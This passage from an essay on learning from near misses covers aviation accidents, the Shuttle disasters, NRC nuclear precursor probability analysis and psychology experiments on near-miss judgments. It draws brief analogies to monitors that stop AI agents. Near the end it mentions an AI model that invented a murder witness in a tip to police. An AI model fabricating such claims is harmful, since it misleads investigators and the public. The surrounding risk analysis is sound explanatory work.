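A regulator can often tell from engineering drawings whether other aircraft share a flaw. In November 2025, an MD-11 cargo jet crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, after its left engine and pylon, the structure that holds the engine to the wing, came off during takeoff. The FAA grounded MD-11s for inspection. Flightradar24's *FAA expands emergency airworthiness directive to DC-10s* reports that the agency soon extended the order to the older DC-10 because the two have similar pylons. This similarity let the FAA act without waiting for a DC-10 to lose an engine.

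Events that look alike can also have different mechanisms. In February 1989 a United Airlines Boeing 747 lost a cargo door over the Pacific, and nine passengers died. The NTSB at first concluded that someone had latched the door improperly. After a salvage team recovered the door from the ocean floor, investigators found that its motor had driven the latches nearly open. The FAA's *Boeing 747-122* gives the likely cause as a failed switch combined with an electrical short. A database might list this event and Windsor together as cargo doors that opened in flight, but improving the DC-10's door handle would not address the likely cause of the 747 accident.

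The revision also shows that investigators can get a mechanism wrong when they have only one event and incomplete evidence. In this case a 747 door had also opened in an earlier event, and the NTSB criticized Boeing and the FAA for acting too slowly after it.

### O-rings and foam on the Space Shuttle

NASA knew for years about the kinds of damage that eventually destroyed two Space Shuttles. Engineers saw such damage on flights that landed safely, and managers increasingly treated the safe landings as evidence that it was acceptable.

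The Shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all. On the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them by 0.053 inches, about a fifth of its thickness. Erosion recurred on later flights. In one experiment, a ring failed only when it was cut about three times as deep as the observed erosion, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster, rejected this reasoning. A safety factor is spare strength beyond what the design calls for, and this design called for no erosion. Nobody understood what determined how deep the erosion went, so it could be much deeper on the next flight.

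The engineers did have a good idea that cold was one cause. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, they found soot had blown past some of the primary O-rings. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, then compressed O-rings in a laboratory and released them to see how quickly they sprang back. At 100°F a ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. NASA formally made the joint problem a constraint on launches that summer, but waived the constraint for each flight.

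On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, Thiokol engineers argued against flying because forecasters expected freezing weather. Managers pointed out that the O-rings sealing the booster joints had suffered damage on warm days as well as cold ones, but their comparison left out the flights without damage. Thiokol's management overruled its engineers, a joint failed, and seven astronauts died. The commission that investigated the accident included the undamaged flights and found that O-rings had heat damage on three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F or more and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

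The early erosion proved that hot gas could reach the seals. The laboratory test explained part of the mechanism, and the flights without damage showed that the mechanism mattered in practice. A known mechanism can make up for the lack of a count, but engineers who have a denominator, such as the total number of flights, should still use it.

Foam insulation regularly broke off the Shuttle's external fuel tank during launch and hit the orbiter, although the design requirements prohibited this. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Large pieces had come off one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, on at least six flights before Columbia's last. In October 2002, one of these pieces dented a booster. NASA assigned engineers to find the cause but let the Shuttle keep flying in the meantime.

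Managers had come to regard foam mainly as a maintenance problem, since it usually damaged heat tiles that workers replaced between flights. In January 2003, a piece weighing about 1.7 pounds hit the front edge of Columbia's left wing. The orbiter broke up on its return to Earth two weeks later, killing its crew of seven.

Nobody had tested what such a large piece of foam would do to that part of the wing. In July 2003 the investigators fired a similar piece at a real wing panel at about 530 miles per hour, and it made a hole roughly 16 inches across. Dozens of earlier flights had landed safely after foam strikes, but most of those strikes had involved smaller pieces or tougher parts of the vehicle, so they provided almost no evidence about this strike.

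### The 737 MAX estimate

After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA estimated how many more crashes to expect. Lion Air Flight 610 had crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down automatically and relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

The same aircraft had a near miss the evening before. With the same faulty sensor, it repeatedly pitched down on its way to Jakarta. That crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail's stabilizer, which stopped MCAS, and completed the flight. Their maintenance entry mentioned faulty speed and altitude readings but not that they had switched off the motor, so the next crew had little warning.

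On November 7 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling the fault to their flight manuals. In early December its engineers completed a risk assessment. The method is fairly simple in outline:

expected crashes = remaining flights × sensor faults per flight × share of faults that end in a crash

The assessment estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed, or roughly one every two or three years. A committee of the House of Representatives published the figure in December 2019. Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the calculation assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to the fault.

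The FAA judged that its new instructions would reduce the risk enough for the 737 MAX to keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another faulty sensor signal, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days.

Even at one crash every three years, the chance of another within 132 days would have been only about 11%. It should have been even lower, because the estimate covered a future fleet of thousands and fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying. The second crash could have been very bad luck, but the weak point looks like the assumption that crews would fail only one time in 100. When the FAA made the estimate, investigators knew of two flights on which the fault had occurred, and one had crashed. If the assumption was right, the chance of any crash in two such flights was only 2%. The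 FAA could reasonably have expected the new instructions to help, because neither Lion Air crew had been told that MCAS existed. But the Ethiopian crew had the instructions and still lost control.

The expected number of crashes is proportional to the share of faults that end in a crash, so a failure rate of one in ten would have raised the estimate from 15 to about 150. The investigators had identified the mechanism correctly and knew exactly which aircraft shared it. But the decision to keep flying also depended on how pilots would behave, and the investigators had much less evidence about that.

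### Close encounters near Reagan airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives figures for the many earlier events. The FAA's data-sharing program reviewed 944,179 commercial operations (takeoffs and landings) between October 2021 and December 2024.

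| Distance between a commercial airplane and a helicopter | Events | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 1.6%, or one in 62 |
| Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 0.009%, or one in 11,000 |

(The NTSB's report prints the second percentage as 0.004%, which does not match its own counts.)

These numbers were ambiguous before the collision, though they look damning in hindsight. Controllers at Reagan routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airplanes by sight, so a close pass could mean that the pilot had made a mistake or was watching the airplane and passing it as agreed. The radar data don't distinguish the two, and the FAA had no standard definition of "too close".

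Another measure made the airport look safer than the national average. Airliners carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and orders the pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. Near Reagan it gave 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But to avoid nuisance alarms, the system withholds these orders below 900 feet on descent, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The measure left out the part of the flight where the danger was greatest, much as BP's injury rate left out explosions.

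The airspace layout was much less ambiguous. Helicopters on the route along the Potomac's east bank had a ceiling of 200 feet. An airplane on a normal approach to runway 33 crossed that bank only about 75 feet above that ceiling, and the gap shrank if the helicopter flew farther out over the river. The route had no defined sideways limit. Several Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that staying below the ceiling would keep them clear of airplanes.

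Of 523 helicopter flights along the northern stretch of the route, which included the collision site, 260 were above the altitude limit at some point. The Black Hawk was also too high.

Anyone could have calculated the 75 feet from the helicopter chart and the angle of descent. FAA rules required an annual review of such charts, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done the reviews for this one. Controllers in the tower, however, had formed a working group after a near miss between an airplane and a military helicopter in 2013. Staff later identified a hotspot where the collision would happen and proposed changes to the helicopter chart, but met resistance within the FAA's air traffic organization. An automated FAA system also flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The staff who reviewed them looked mostly for broken rules and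 classified none as a near midair collision.

The NTSB's final report made 74 findings and 50 recommendations. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision* (2026) quotes the probable cause, which begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyze the data sufficiently or act in time.

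In her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) presented the board's analysis that separation by sight had worked so often that controllers came to expect it to work. This made a failure harder to notice, especially for a busy controller. So the earlier uneventful passes were poor evidence of safety, and they may also have made the system slightly less safe.

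Six weeks after the collision, the NTSB (2025) called the arrangement "an intolerable risk to aviation safety" and asked the FAA to ban helicopters from that stretch when airplanes were using the runway. The FAA removed the stretch from its charts three days later. The FAA could have done this years earlier, because the 75-foot figure did not depend on anything learned from the crash.

### The hindsight objection

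These cases share a drawback with the United flight near Dulles. They are famous because disasters followed them, but most warnings are not followed by a disaster. Someone who dismissed each of the 15,214 close encounters near Reagan as harmless would have been right every time. In 1972 the FAA was also receiving reports of many other faults, most of which never killed anyone. After a disaster it is easy to pick out the report that mattered, but officials at the time had to choose among all of them. Psychologists have also found, in experiments on near misses, that hindsight makes people judge past decisions more harshly.

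The objection is correct about frequency. Histories of disasters leave out false warnings, but they also leave out warnings that worked, because acting on a warning may prevent the accident that would have made it famous. If the FAA had forced airlines to fix the DC-10 door properly in 1972, few people today would have heard of the Windsor incident.

Engineers can check a mechanism without waiting for an accident. The NTSB published its finding that the DC-10 handle would close under 120 pounds of force, along with the remedy, 20 months before the Paris crash. Thiokol measured the stiffness of cold O-rings before Challenger, and the gap over the Potomac was already 75 feet before the collision there. All three findings would still stand if the later flights had landed safely, which is a useful test for hindsight.

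The foam case is weaker, because a critic can fairly say that the danger looks obvious only in hindsight. Before the Columbia accident, engineers knew that foam came off and hit the orbiter, but they had not shown that it could break the wing. The decision not to test this is harder to defend, because the test was possible beforehand and would have cost far less than an orbiter.

Checking a mechanism can establish that an accident is possible and which aircraft are exposed, but how urgently to act can still depend heavily on a probability that nobody has measured well, as it did with the 737 MAX. Regulators can't ground a fleet for every fault that might combine with others to cause a crash. The case for acting on one event is therefore strongest when the remedy is a small burden compared with the possible harm, as it was for a door linkage or a few miles of helicopter route. When the remedy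 is a large burden, someone has to estimate how likely the remaining steps to an accident are. Nuclear regulators have tried to do this systematically since 1979.

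## Nuclear precursor analysis: how close an event came to an accident

The NRC estimates the probability that a failure or disturbance at an American nuclear plant would have ended in core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program has analyzed events as far back as 1969. Each event gets a single probability, so the agency can compare a broken pump at one plant with a power failure at another.

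### The warning before Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a valve that fed water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. The operators misread a rising water level as a sign that the reactor had plenty of coolant, so they cut back the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes they realized what was wrong and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel was unharmed.

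Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a plant from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators made the same mistake about the water level. This reactor had been running at nearly full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. A presidential commission found that a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned his company in February 1978 that operators might cut off emergency cooling too early in such an event, but the company had not passed the warning to the plants.

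By then a review group had already advised the NRC to study events like the one at Davis-Besse. The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had used event trees to estimate the risk of a nuclear accident, but it relied much more on calculation than on operating experience. In 1978 the review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, recommended applying the same kind of analysis to significant precursors as they occurred. The NRC started the program in the summer of 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island. The first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), covered about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors.

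The scores make it doubtful that the program would have prevented Three Mile Island if it had started two years earlier. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists 57 significant precursors, the most serious class, and gives the September 1977 event a probability of about 1 in 1,000, tied for the lowest on the list. Less than three months later, operators testing the same plant's two emergency feedwater pumps found that neither could work properly. That discovery scored 30 times higher, so an official with both numbers would have had good reason to worry about the pumps first.

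The September event was such a good warning because operators at similar plants were likely to share the misunderstanding of the operators involved. Investigators could have found this by studying the mechanism, as they did with the DC-10 door, without estimating a probability.

### From an event report to a probability

By law, plants must report failures of safety equipment and departures from the terms of their licenses. Analysts first screen these reports, keeping those that describe complicated shutdowns, losses of outside power, coolant leaks, failures of important safety systems, and anything else that an experienced reviewer thinks could have led to core damage. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and screening eliminated 141. Nine of the other 24 were precursors, and inspectors identified a tenth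 for which the plant had filed no event report.

Next, the analysts place the event on an event tree. The tree starts with an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, and forks at each barrier, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the probability of that sequence. The failure probabilities often come from fault trees, which work backward from a system's failure to the parts that could cause it, such as a pump, its valves and its power supply.

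The NRC has a computer model of this kind for each plant, and the analysts change it to match the event. If a pump failed, they set its failure probability to 1. If it failed because of poor maintenance, they also raise the failure probability of similar pumps, since the same people may have made the same mistake on those. They don't change the failure probability of barriers that worked. They also estimate the chance that operators could have repaired the equipment or found a substitute in time.

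Finally, the analysts add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in core damage. The total is the conditional core damage probability, the probability of core damage given the initiating event and the failures that occurred. A second analyst checks the work. If the result is high enough to count as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on it.

### Why a barrier that worked could have failed

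Suppose a plant loses outside power, one of its two emergency generators fails to start, and the other starts and keeps the reactor cool. If analysts set the second generator's failure probability to zero because it worked, the probability of core damage would also be zero. They would get zero for every event that stopped short of an accident, so they could not distinguish a close call from a routine shutdown.

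The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2017 Annual Report* (2018) uses a "failure memory" approach, which keeps the failures that occurred and treats the successes as partly luck. In effect, the analysis estimates how often core damage would follow if the same event happened repeatedly with the same equipment broken. Analysts have to calculate this because they can't repeat a power failure at a real plant hundreds of times, the way researchers can repeat some recorded AI runs.

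It makes sense to treat the two generators differently because a generator that fails was often already broken before the power went out, and so would have failed in any repetition of the event. The one that started may be a normal generator that starts 98 times out of 100. Such generators have been tested thousands of times, so one more success hardly changes the estimate of their reliability.

The rule is harder to defend when the failure was bad luck. If a generator in good condition fails once in 50 attempts and happened to fail this time, most repetitions of the event would go better than the analysis assumes. Because the rule counts chance failures but ignores chance successes, it makes such events look somewhat more dangerous than they were. This does little harm when the NRC is ranking events, but it causes trouble when anyone adds the numbers together.

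### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A plant loses outside power and its first emergency generator is broken, so both events have a probability of 1. The second generator has a 2% chance of failing. If it fails, a steam-driven pump can cool the reactor for four hours, until the batteries that control the pump run out. There is a 10% chance that outside power will still be off by then. The pump itself has a 5% chance of failing. If it fails too, the operators have only one hour, and there is a 50% chance that outside power will still be off when that hour ends.

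| Second generator | Steam-driven pump | Outside power | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | 0.98 | Safe |
| Fails | Works | Back within four hours | 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.0171 | Safe |
| Fails | Works | Still off after four hours | 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0019 | Core damage |
| Fails | Fails | Back within one hour | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | Safe |
| Fails | Fails | Still off after one hour | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | Core damage |

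Two sequences end in core damage, and their probabilities add up to 0.0024, or about 1 in 400. This sum is the conditional core damage probability.

If the first generator had been sound, with a 2% chance of failing, the answer would have been 50 times smaller, at 0.000048. That assumes the two generators fail independently, which depends on why the first one failed. If it broke because mechanics had fitted the wrong part, and they might have fitted the same part to the second, the analysts could raise the second generator's failure probability from 2% to, say, 20%. That would make the original answer ten times larger, at 0.024.

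Real plants usually have more barriers than this. In August 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to both reactors at North Anna in Virginia while the steam-driven pump for Unit 1 was out of service for testing. The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* gives Unit 1 a probability of 3 in 10,000. A two-to-three-hour loss of outside power at Wolf Creek in Kansas the following January scored 5 in 10,000.

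### Broken equipment that nobody needed

For a precursor without an initiating event, the analysts calculate how much the broken equipment raised the probability of core damage while it was out of action. They take the probability of core damage with the equipment broken and subtract the probability for the same period with the equipment in its normal state.

Suppose that mechanics at the invented plant had discovered the broken generator during a test, after it had been useless for 73 days, or a fifth of a year. If the plant loses outside power once every 20 years on average, it could expect 0.01 losses in that time. The increase is:

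0.01 × (0.0024 − 0.000048) = about 0.0000235, or 1 in 43,000

The same broken generator scores about 100 times lower than before because the plant probably wouldn't have needed it during those 73 days.

A degraded condition is a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least 1 in 1,000,000. If the increase is at least 1 in 1,000, it is a significant precursor, which the NRC must report to Congress. The 1 in 1,000 threshold also applies to initiating events, so the invented power loss would be a significant precursor and the invented discovery an ordinary one. The NRC also uses an intermediate class, "important" precursors, which starts at 1 in 10,000. An event in this class generally involves more risk than most plants' own models predict for a year of operation.

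For initiating events, the lower threshold varies by plant. It is either 1 in 1,000,000 or the probability of a particular loss of normal cooling in the plant's model, whichever is higher. In March 2024 a transformer caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana and the reactor shut down automatically. The event scored about 6 in 1,000,000, but Waterford's threshold is 18 in 1,000,000, so it did not count as a precursor. A loss of outside power at South Texas that July scored only 4 in 1,000,000 but did count, because the threshold there is lower. The number of precursors therefore depends partly on where the NRC sets its thresholds.

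### Davis-Besse in 2002

The most recent significant precursor also occurred at Davis-Besse. In early 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles on the reactor vessel's lid found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity through more than six inches of the lid's steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the coolant.

Nothing had burst, so this was a degraded condition. The NRC estimated that it raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000. The estimate included two other problems found at the plant. If the lining had burst, the emergency pumps would eventually have had to reuse spilled coolant from a sump at the bottom of the building. Debris might have clogged the sump's screen, and the high-pressure pumps might have deteriorated while pumping that water.

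These problems belonged to the same accident sequence. The cavity made a leak more likely, and the other two problems made the plant less likely to survive one. Analyzing each problem separately, with everything else in its normal state, would have missed much of the danger. In a separate program that grades owners' mistakes, the NRC usually analyzes one deficiency at a time, which is one reason the agency keeps the precursor program.

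The case also shows how hard some of the inputs are to estimate. The NRC can learn from test records how often generators fail to start, but no plant had a record of how long a thin lining holds when the steel behind it is gone. Precursor analysis could estimate how dangerous the cavity was only after someone had found it by looking at the lid.

### Totals and trends

The NRC had recorded 909 precursors by the end of 2017. It counted 74 from 2015 to 2024, compared with 149 from 2008 to 2017. The more recent count was the lowest for any ten-year period since the program began. No event between 2002 and the end of 2024 qualified as a significant precursor.

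About 65% of the total risk from the 74 precursors comes from two of them, both losses of outside power. A plant or regulator could therefore succeed in reducing the number of precursors while leaving most of the risk in place. Safety managers have the same problem with Heinrich's triangle.

Latent conditions can also last a long time. Of the 99 precursors between 2008 and 2017 that involved degraded equipment, 24% had existed for at least ten years before anyone found them. Emergency generators, a more recent concern, were involved in 16 precursors between 2022 and 2024, which ties the record for a three-year period.

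The long-term decline is probably real, but changes in method make its size uncertain. In the 1970s and 1980s, screeners usually dismissed the failure of a single piece of safety equipment if a backup was available. The NRC later found that some of these failures are serious enough to count, so the early totals are probably too low. But the simpler calculations analysts used until 1992 may have exaggerated how serious some events were. Sattison thought in 2004 that the methods had changed too much for anyone to determine overall risk trends from the program's reports.

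Short-term trends can also mislead because they can arise by chance. Only one important precursor occurred between 2003 and 2009, and then seven occurred between 2010 and 2012. The NRC calculated that a constant rate would produce such a strong trend only about four times in 1,000. No important precursors occurred in the next five years, and the trend disappeared. The agency tests several groups of precursors every year, so it should expect an occasional false alarm.

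It should be equally cautious about good news. The 2024 report treats the lack of a rising trend as a sign that the industry's safety programs and the NRC's oversight remain effective. But with only two important precursors in the decade, the underlying rate could have doubled halfway through without producing a statistically significant change.

### Adding precursors to get an accident rate

Minarick and Kukielka also used their precursors to estimate how often American reactors would have an accident. The basic calculation is:

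accident rate = sum of the precursors' probabilities ÷ number of reactor-years

A precursor with a 1 in 100 probability of leading to an accident counts as a hundredth of an accident, and Three Mile Island counts as a whole one. This method is attractive because a rate estimated from one real accident is very uncertain, and 169 partial accidents seem to provide much more information.

The estimate from precursor analysis was between 1.7 and 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Sattison gives the figure as 2.3, which would mean an accident about every four years in a fleet of 100 reactors. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated one meltdown in about 20,000 reactor-years, a rate more than 40 times lower than Sattison's figure. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reviewed the new estimate and argued that it was too high.

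One objection is that the method counts the same risk more than once. Suppose core damage requires a loss of outside power while a plant's emergency generators are broken. Over 1,000 reactor-years there are 100 power losses, and the generators are broken 1% of the time. The expected number of accidents is 100 × 0.01, or one.

Adding up the precursors gives a total of close to three accidents, although the true figure is one. Each power loss scores 0.01, the chance that the generators are broken, so the power losses together contribute about one accident. The generators are broken for a total of ten reactor-years, in which one power loss is expected, so these periods also contribute about one. The accident itself, if it happens, contributes another.

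Any one of these contributions would be a reasonable estimate by itself, but adding them together is a mistake. Minarick and Kukielka included all three kinds of evidence: initiating events, equipment failures without initiating events, and the accident at Three Mile Island. But they left out many minor failures, so the threefold error in this example does not show how large theirs was.

The models were another weakness. Except for unusual events, the study used one set of event trees for each of the two main types of American reactor, and often used average failure rates. It adjusted these for individual plants where it could, but two plants of the same type can have different pumps, power supplies and emergency procedures. According to the report's foreword, this could make the estimate too high or too low. The analysts also had to judge how often operators would repair a failed system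 in time.

A few events dominated the sum as well. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of it, and a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California also contributed heavily. In his preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report, William Cottrell of Oak Ridge National Laboratory asked whether an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected once every four years or once every 100. He thought the estimate might be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or even 100. He added that, with so much uncertainty, the estimate might not really conflict with the Reactor Safety Study.

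Owners also altered equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island, so the average for 1969 to 1979 no longer described the plants as they were. The next report, on 1980 and 1981, estimated a rate of 1.6 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, about one-fourteenth of the earlier estimate. Some of that drop may have been luck, because very serious events are rare enough that two years could easily pass without one.

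The later record supports the lower figure. American commercial reactors have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core-damage accident. The 1982 estimate would have implied about nine accidents in that time, and the estimate for 1980 and 1981 fewer than one. The 1982 figure may still have been right about the 1970s, since the repairs may have made the difference. Precursors are collected so that people can act on them, and when people do, a rate based on those precursors can quickly go out of date.

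Vicki Bier, a risk analyst at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and other researchers looked for better ways to use the data. One way to avoid the double counting is to estimate how often power losses occur and how often generators are broken, and multiply the two. But this assumes generators are as reliable in a real emergency as in a test, and a flood that cuts off outside power may also flood the generators.

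*An Application of Copulas to Accident Precursor Analysis* (Yi and Bier, 1998) treats a safety system's failure probabilities in normal conditions and in an accident as two uncertain numbers that are probably related. It links them with a copula, a mathematical function that describes how two uncertain quantities vary together. A failed test then also raises the estimated probability that the system would fail in an accident, by an amount that depends on the assumed relationship. Precursors are especially useful because they sometimes show several things going wrong together, which tests of separate parts cannot do. However, the analyst has to choose the relationship in advance, and this choice can strongly affect the answer when data are scarce.

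In its reports on the mid-1980s, the NRC stopped giving an industry-wide accident rate and instead listed how many precursors fell into each probability range. It still adds up the risk from precursors each year, but uses the total as an index to watch for changes.

### What the method needs

Precursor analysis only works if the analysts agree on which accident they are trying to avoid. For the NRC this is core damage, a physical condition that means roughly the same thing at every plant. The program therefore excludes problems that do not raise the risk of core damage, such as a security problem that inspectors found at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in 2024, even though it was serious enough for a formal finding.

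The event tree must also include most of the important ways to reach that accident, and this has long been difficult. In 1990 analysts identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyze or too poorly documented. The number set aside later fell as the models improved, and the NRC had added earthquakes to all its plant models by the end of 2017.

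As of 2024, however, most of the models did not include fires or floods that start inside the plant. Analysts have to estimate these risks separately, often without a precise number. This gap matters because the Browns Ferry fire has the highest score on the NRC's list of significant precursors, at 4 in 10. The fire started when an engineer used a candle to check for air leaks, and it damaged cables that served many safety systems at once. A tree that gave each of those systems its usual, independent chance of failing would have made the event look almost impossible.

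Finally, the analysts need to know how often each barrier fails. The nuclear industry can provide unusually good data on this because plants test their safety equipment regularly and the NRC stations inspectors at every plant. Sattison describes compliance with the reporting rules as "virtually absolute", a description that would not fit voluntary systems such as the ASRS.

Even so, the data are much better for machines than for people. In January 2012 an electrical fault at the Byron plant in Illinois cut off outside power in a way the plant's protective equipment was not designed to detect. The emergency generators could not take over until operators recognized the problem and disconnected the faulty supply. The NRC's first quick estimate of the probability of core damage, which it used to decide how thoroughly to inspect, was 7 in a million. That estimate left out the possibility that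 the generators would fail to supply the safety equipment. A revised estimate was 40 in a million, and the final precursor analysis gave 100 in a million. The final figure depended heavily on the assumed probability of operator error.

Corrections can also lower an estimate. A quick estimate for an event at Catawba in South Carolina that April was 100 in 1,000,000, and the final figure was 9 in 1,000,000. Both cases involved reactors with detailed models and decades of operating records, yet the estimates changed by a factor of more than ten as analysts learned more. The estimates can separate a very close call from a minor fault, but they can't reliably rank two events whose scores differ by a factor of two or three.

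The chance that several barriers will fail together is hard to measure, in nuclear plants and in AI systems, because tests usually examine one barrier at a time. The risk from sabotage is even harder to measure, and the precursor program does not analyze security events. If a generator has failed twice in 100 tests, that record helps predict whether it will work in a storm, but it is very little help in predicting whether it will work after an attack by someone who knows where it is.

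## How people judge near misses: experiments and studies of organizations

The NRC's analysts score events using a written rule: keep the failures and treat the successes as partly luck. Most people who hear about a near miss have no such rule. Some conclude that a disaster almost happened, and others that the safeguards work. Psychologists have run experiments to find out which conclusion people usually draw, and sociologists have looked for the answer in organizations' records.

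### When reassurance is reasonable

Either conclusion can be correct, depending on what a person knew beforehand. In this invented example, an alarm is supposed to stop operators from overfilling a chemical tank. A new manager thinks the operators overfill the tank in either 1% or 10% of years and the alarm fails either 1% or 50% of the time, with both values in each pair equally likely. The averages are 5.5% and 25.5%, so the manager estimates the yearly chance of a spill as 0.055 × 0.255, or 1.4%.

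Then the operators overfill the tank and the alarm works. Overfilling is ten times as likely if the higher figure is right, so the manager's average for overfilling rises to 9.2%. The alarm's success is about twice as likely if the alarm is a good one, so the average for alarm failure falls to 17.4%. The new chance of a spill is 1.6%, hardly more than before. Other people can start with better information and reach different answers:

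| What the person knew beforehand | Yearly chance of a spill, before | Yearly chance of a spill, after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither figure | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Operators overfill the tank in 10% of years | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| The alarm fails 25.5% of the time | 1.4% | 2.3% |

Someone who already knows how often the operators overfill the tank learns only about the alarm from a near miss, and should feel safer. They should worry more if they instead already know the alarm's record, because they then learn only about the operators. The NRC is usually in the second situation with well-tested equipment such as emergency generators. A developer whose monitor has just stopped an AI agent may not have a good estimate of how often the agent misbehaves or how reliably the monitor stops it.

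So feeling safer after a near miss is a mistake only if people feel safer than their information justifies, and an experiment has to show that they do.

### The spacecraft experiments

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, came close to showing this. Their participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, read about the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project who was short of time and didn't investigate a possible design flaw. In one version the mission succeeded. In another the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the sun's position happened to save the mission. In the third the flaw caused the same problem and the spacecraft was lost.

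Participants gave the lucky manager about the same ratings as the successful one, and rated the manager who lost the spacecraft significantly differently from both. This is hard to justify. The lucky and the unlucky manager had made the same decisions and had the same flaw, and differed only in the position of the sun. The ratings should have put those two together, because the successful mission was the only one in which nothing had revealed a flaw. (A failure to find a difference between two groups doesn't prove that they are the same, but the gap between the lucky and unlucky managers is informative anyway.)

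In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested how knowing about near misses affects people's next decision. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to keep driving when a dust storm might wreck its wheels. Everyone got the same data on wheel failures, but one group also got a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

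Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They had considered another explanation, that those participants reasoned like the person in the table who learns only about the alarm and thought the rover's wheels might be stronger than the data suggest because it had survived earlier storms. Dillon and Tinsley speculated that the feeling of risk comes from associations in memory, while the probability estimate comes from applying rules. If they are right, giving people a more accurate probability may not make them more careful.

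The same team found a similar pattern with floods and hurricanes. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people with a near miss in their past chose less flood insurance than others, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters responded the same way as the general public.

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the spacecraft experiments. The closest is a study of pilots by Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey, which Dolan (2019) describes in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*. They asked 142 pilots to read about flights that took off into doubtful weather without a pilot qualified to fly on instruments. Some flights were uneventful, some entered cloud and turned back safely, and some entered cloud and crashed. Participants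 judged the quality of the decision and the risk taken to be much the same in the close calls as in the uneventful flights.

This supports Dillon and Tinsley's result. However, turning around inside a cloud takes some skill, so a reader could reasonably give that pilot some credit, whereas the spacecraft manager had no control over the sun. Most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so airline crews might respond differently.

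### Disasters that almost happened

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) argued in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that a near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger the next time and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost occurred take more precautions. The researchers found this pattern in scenarios about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with varying experience of the hazard.

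Researchers call a near miss "resilient" if it reassures people and "vulnerable" if it alarms them. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that the difference often depends on whether an account mentions the harm the event could have caused. People who hear only that a storm left a house unharmed are less likely to prepare for the next storm than people who also hear that the house was nearly damaged.

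The false tip to the Philadelphia police could be described as either kind of near miss. An accurate account could emphasize that the tip went to spam, or that an AI model had invented a witness to a murder. The experiments suggest that readers of the second account would want more done about the incident.

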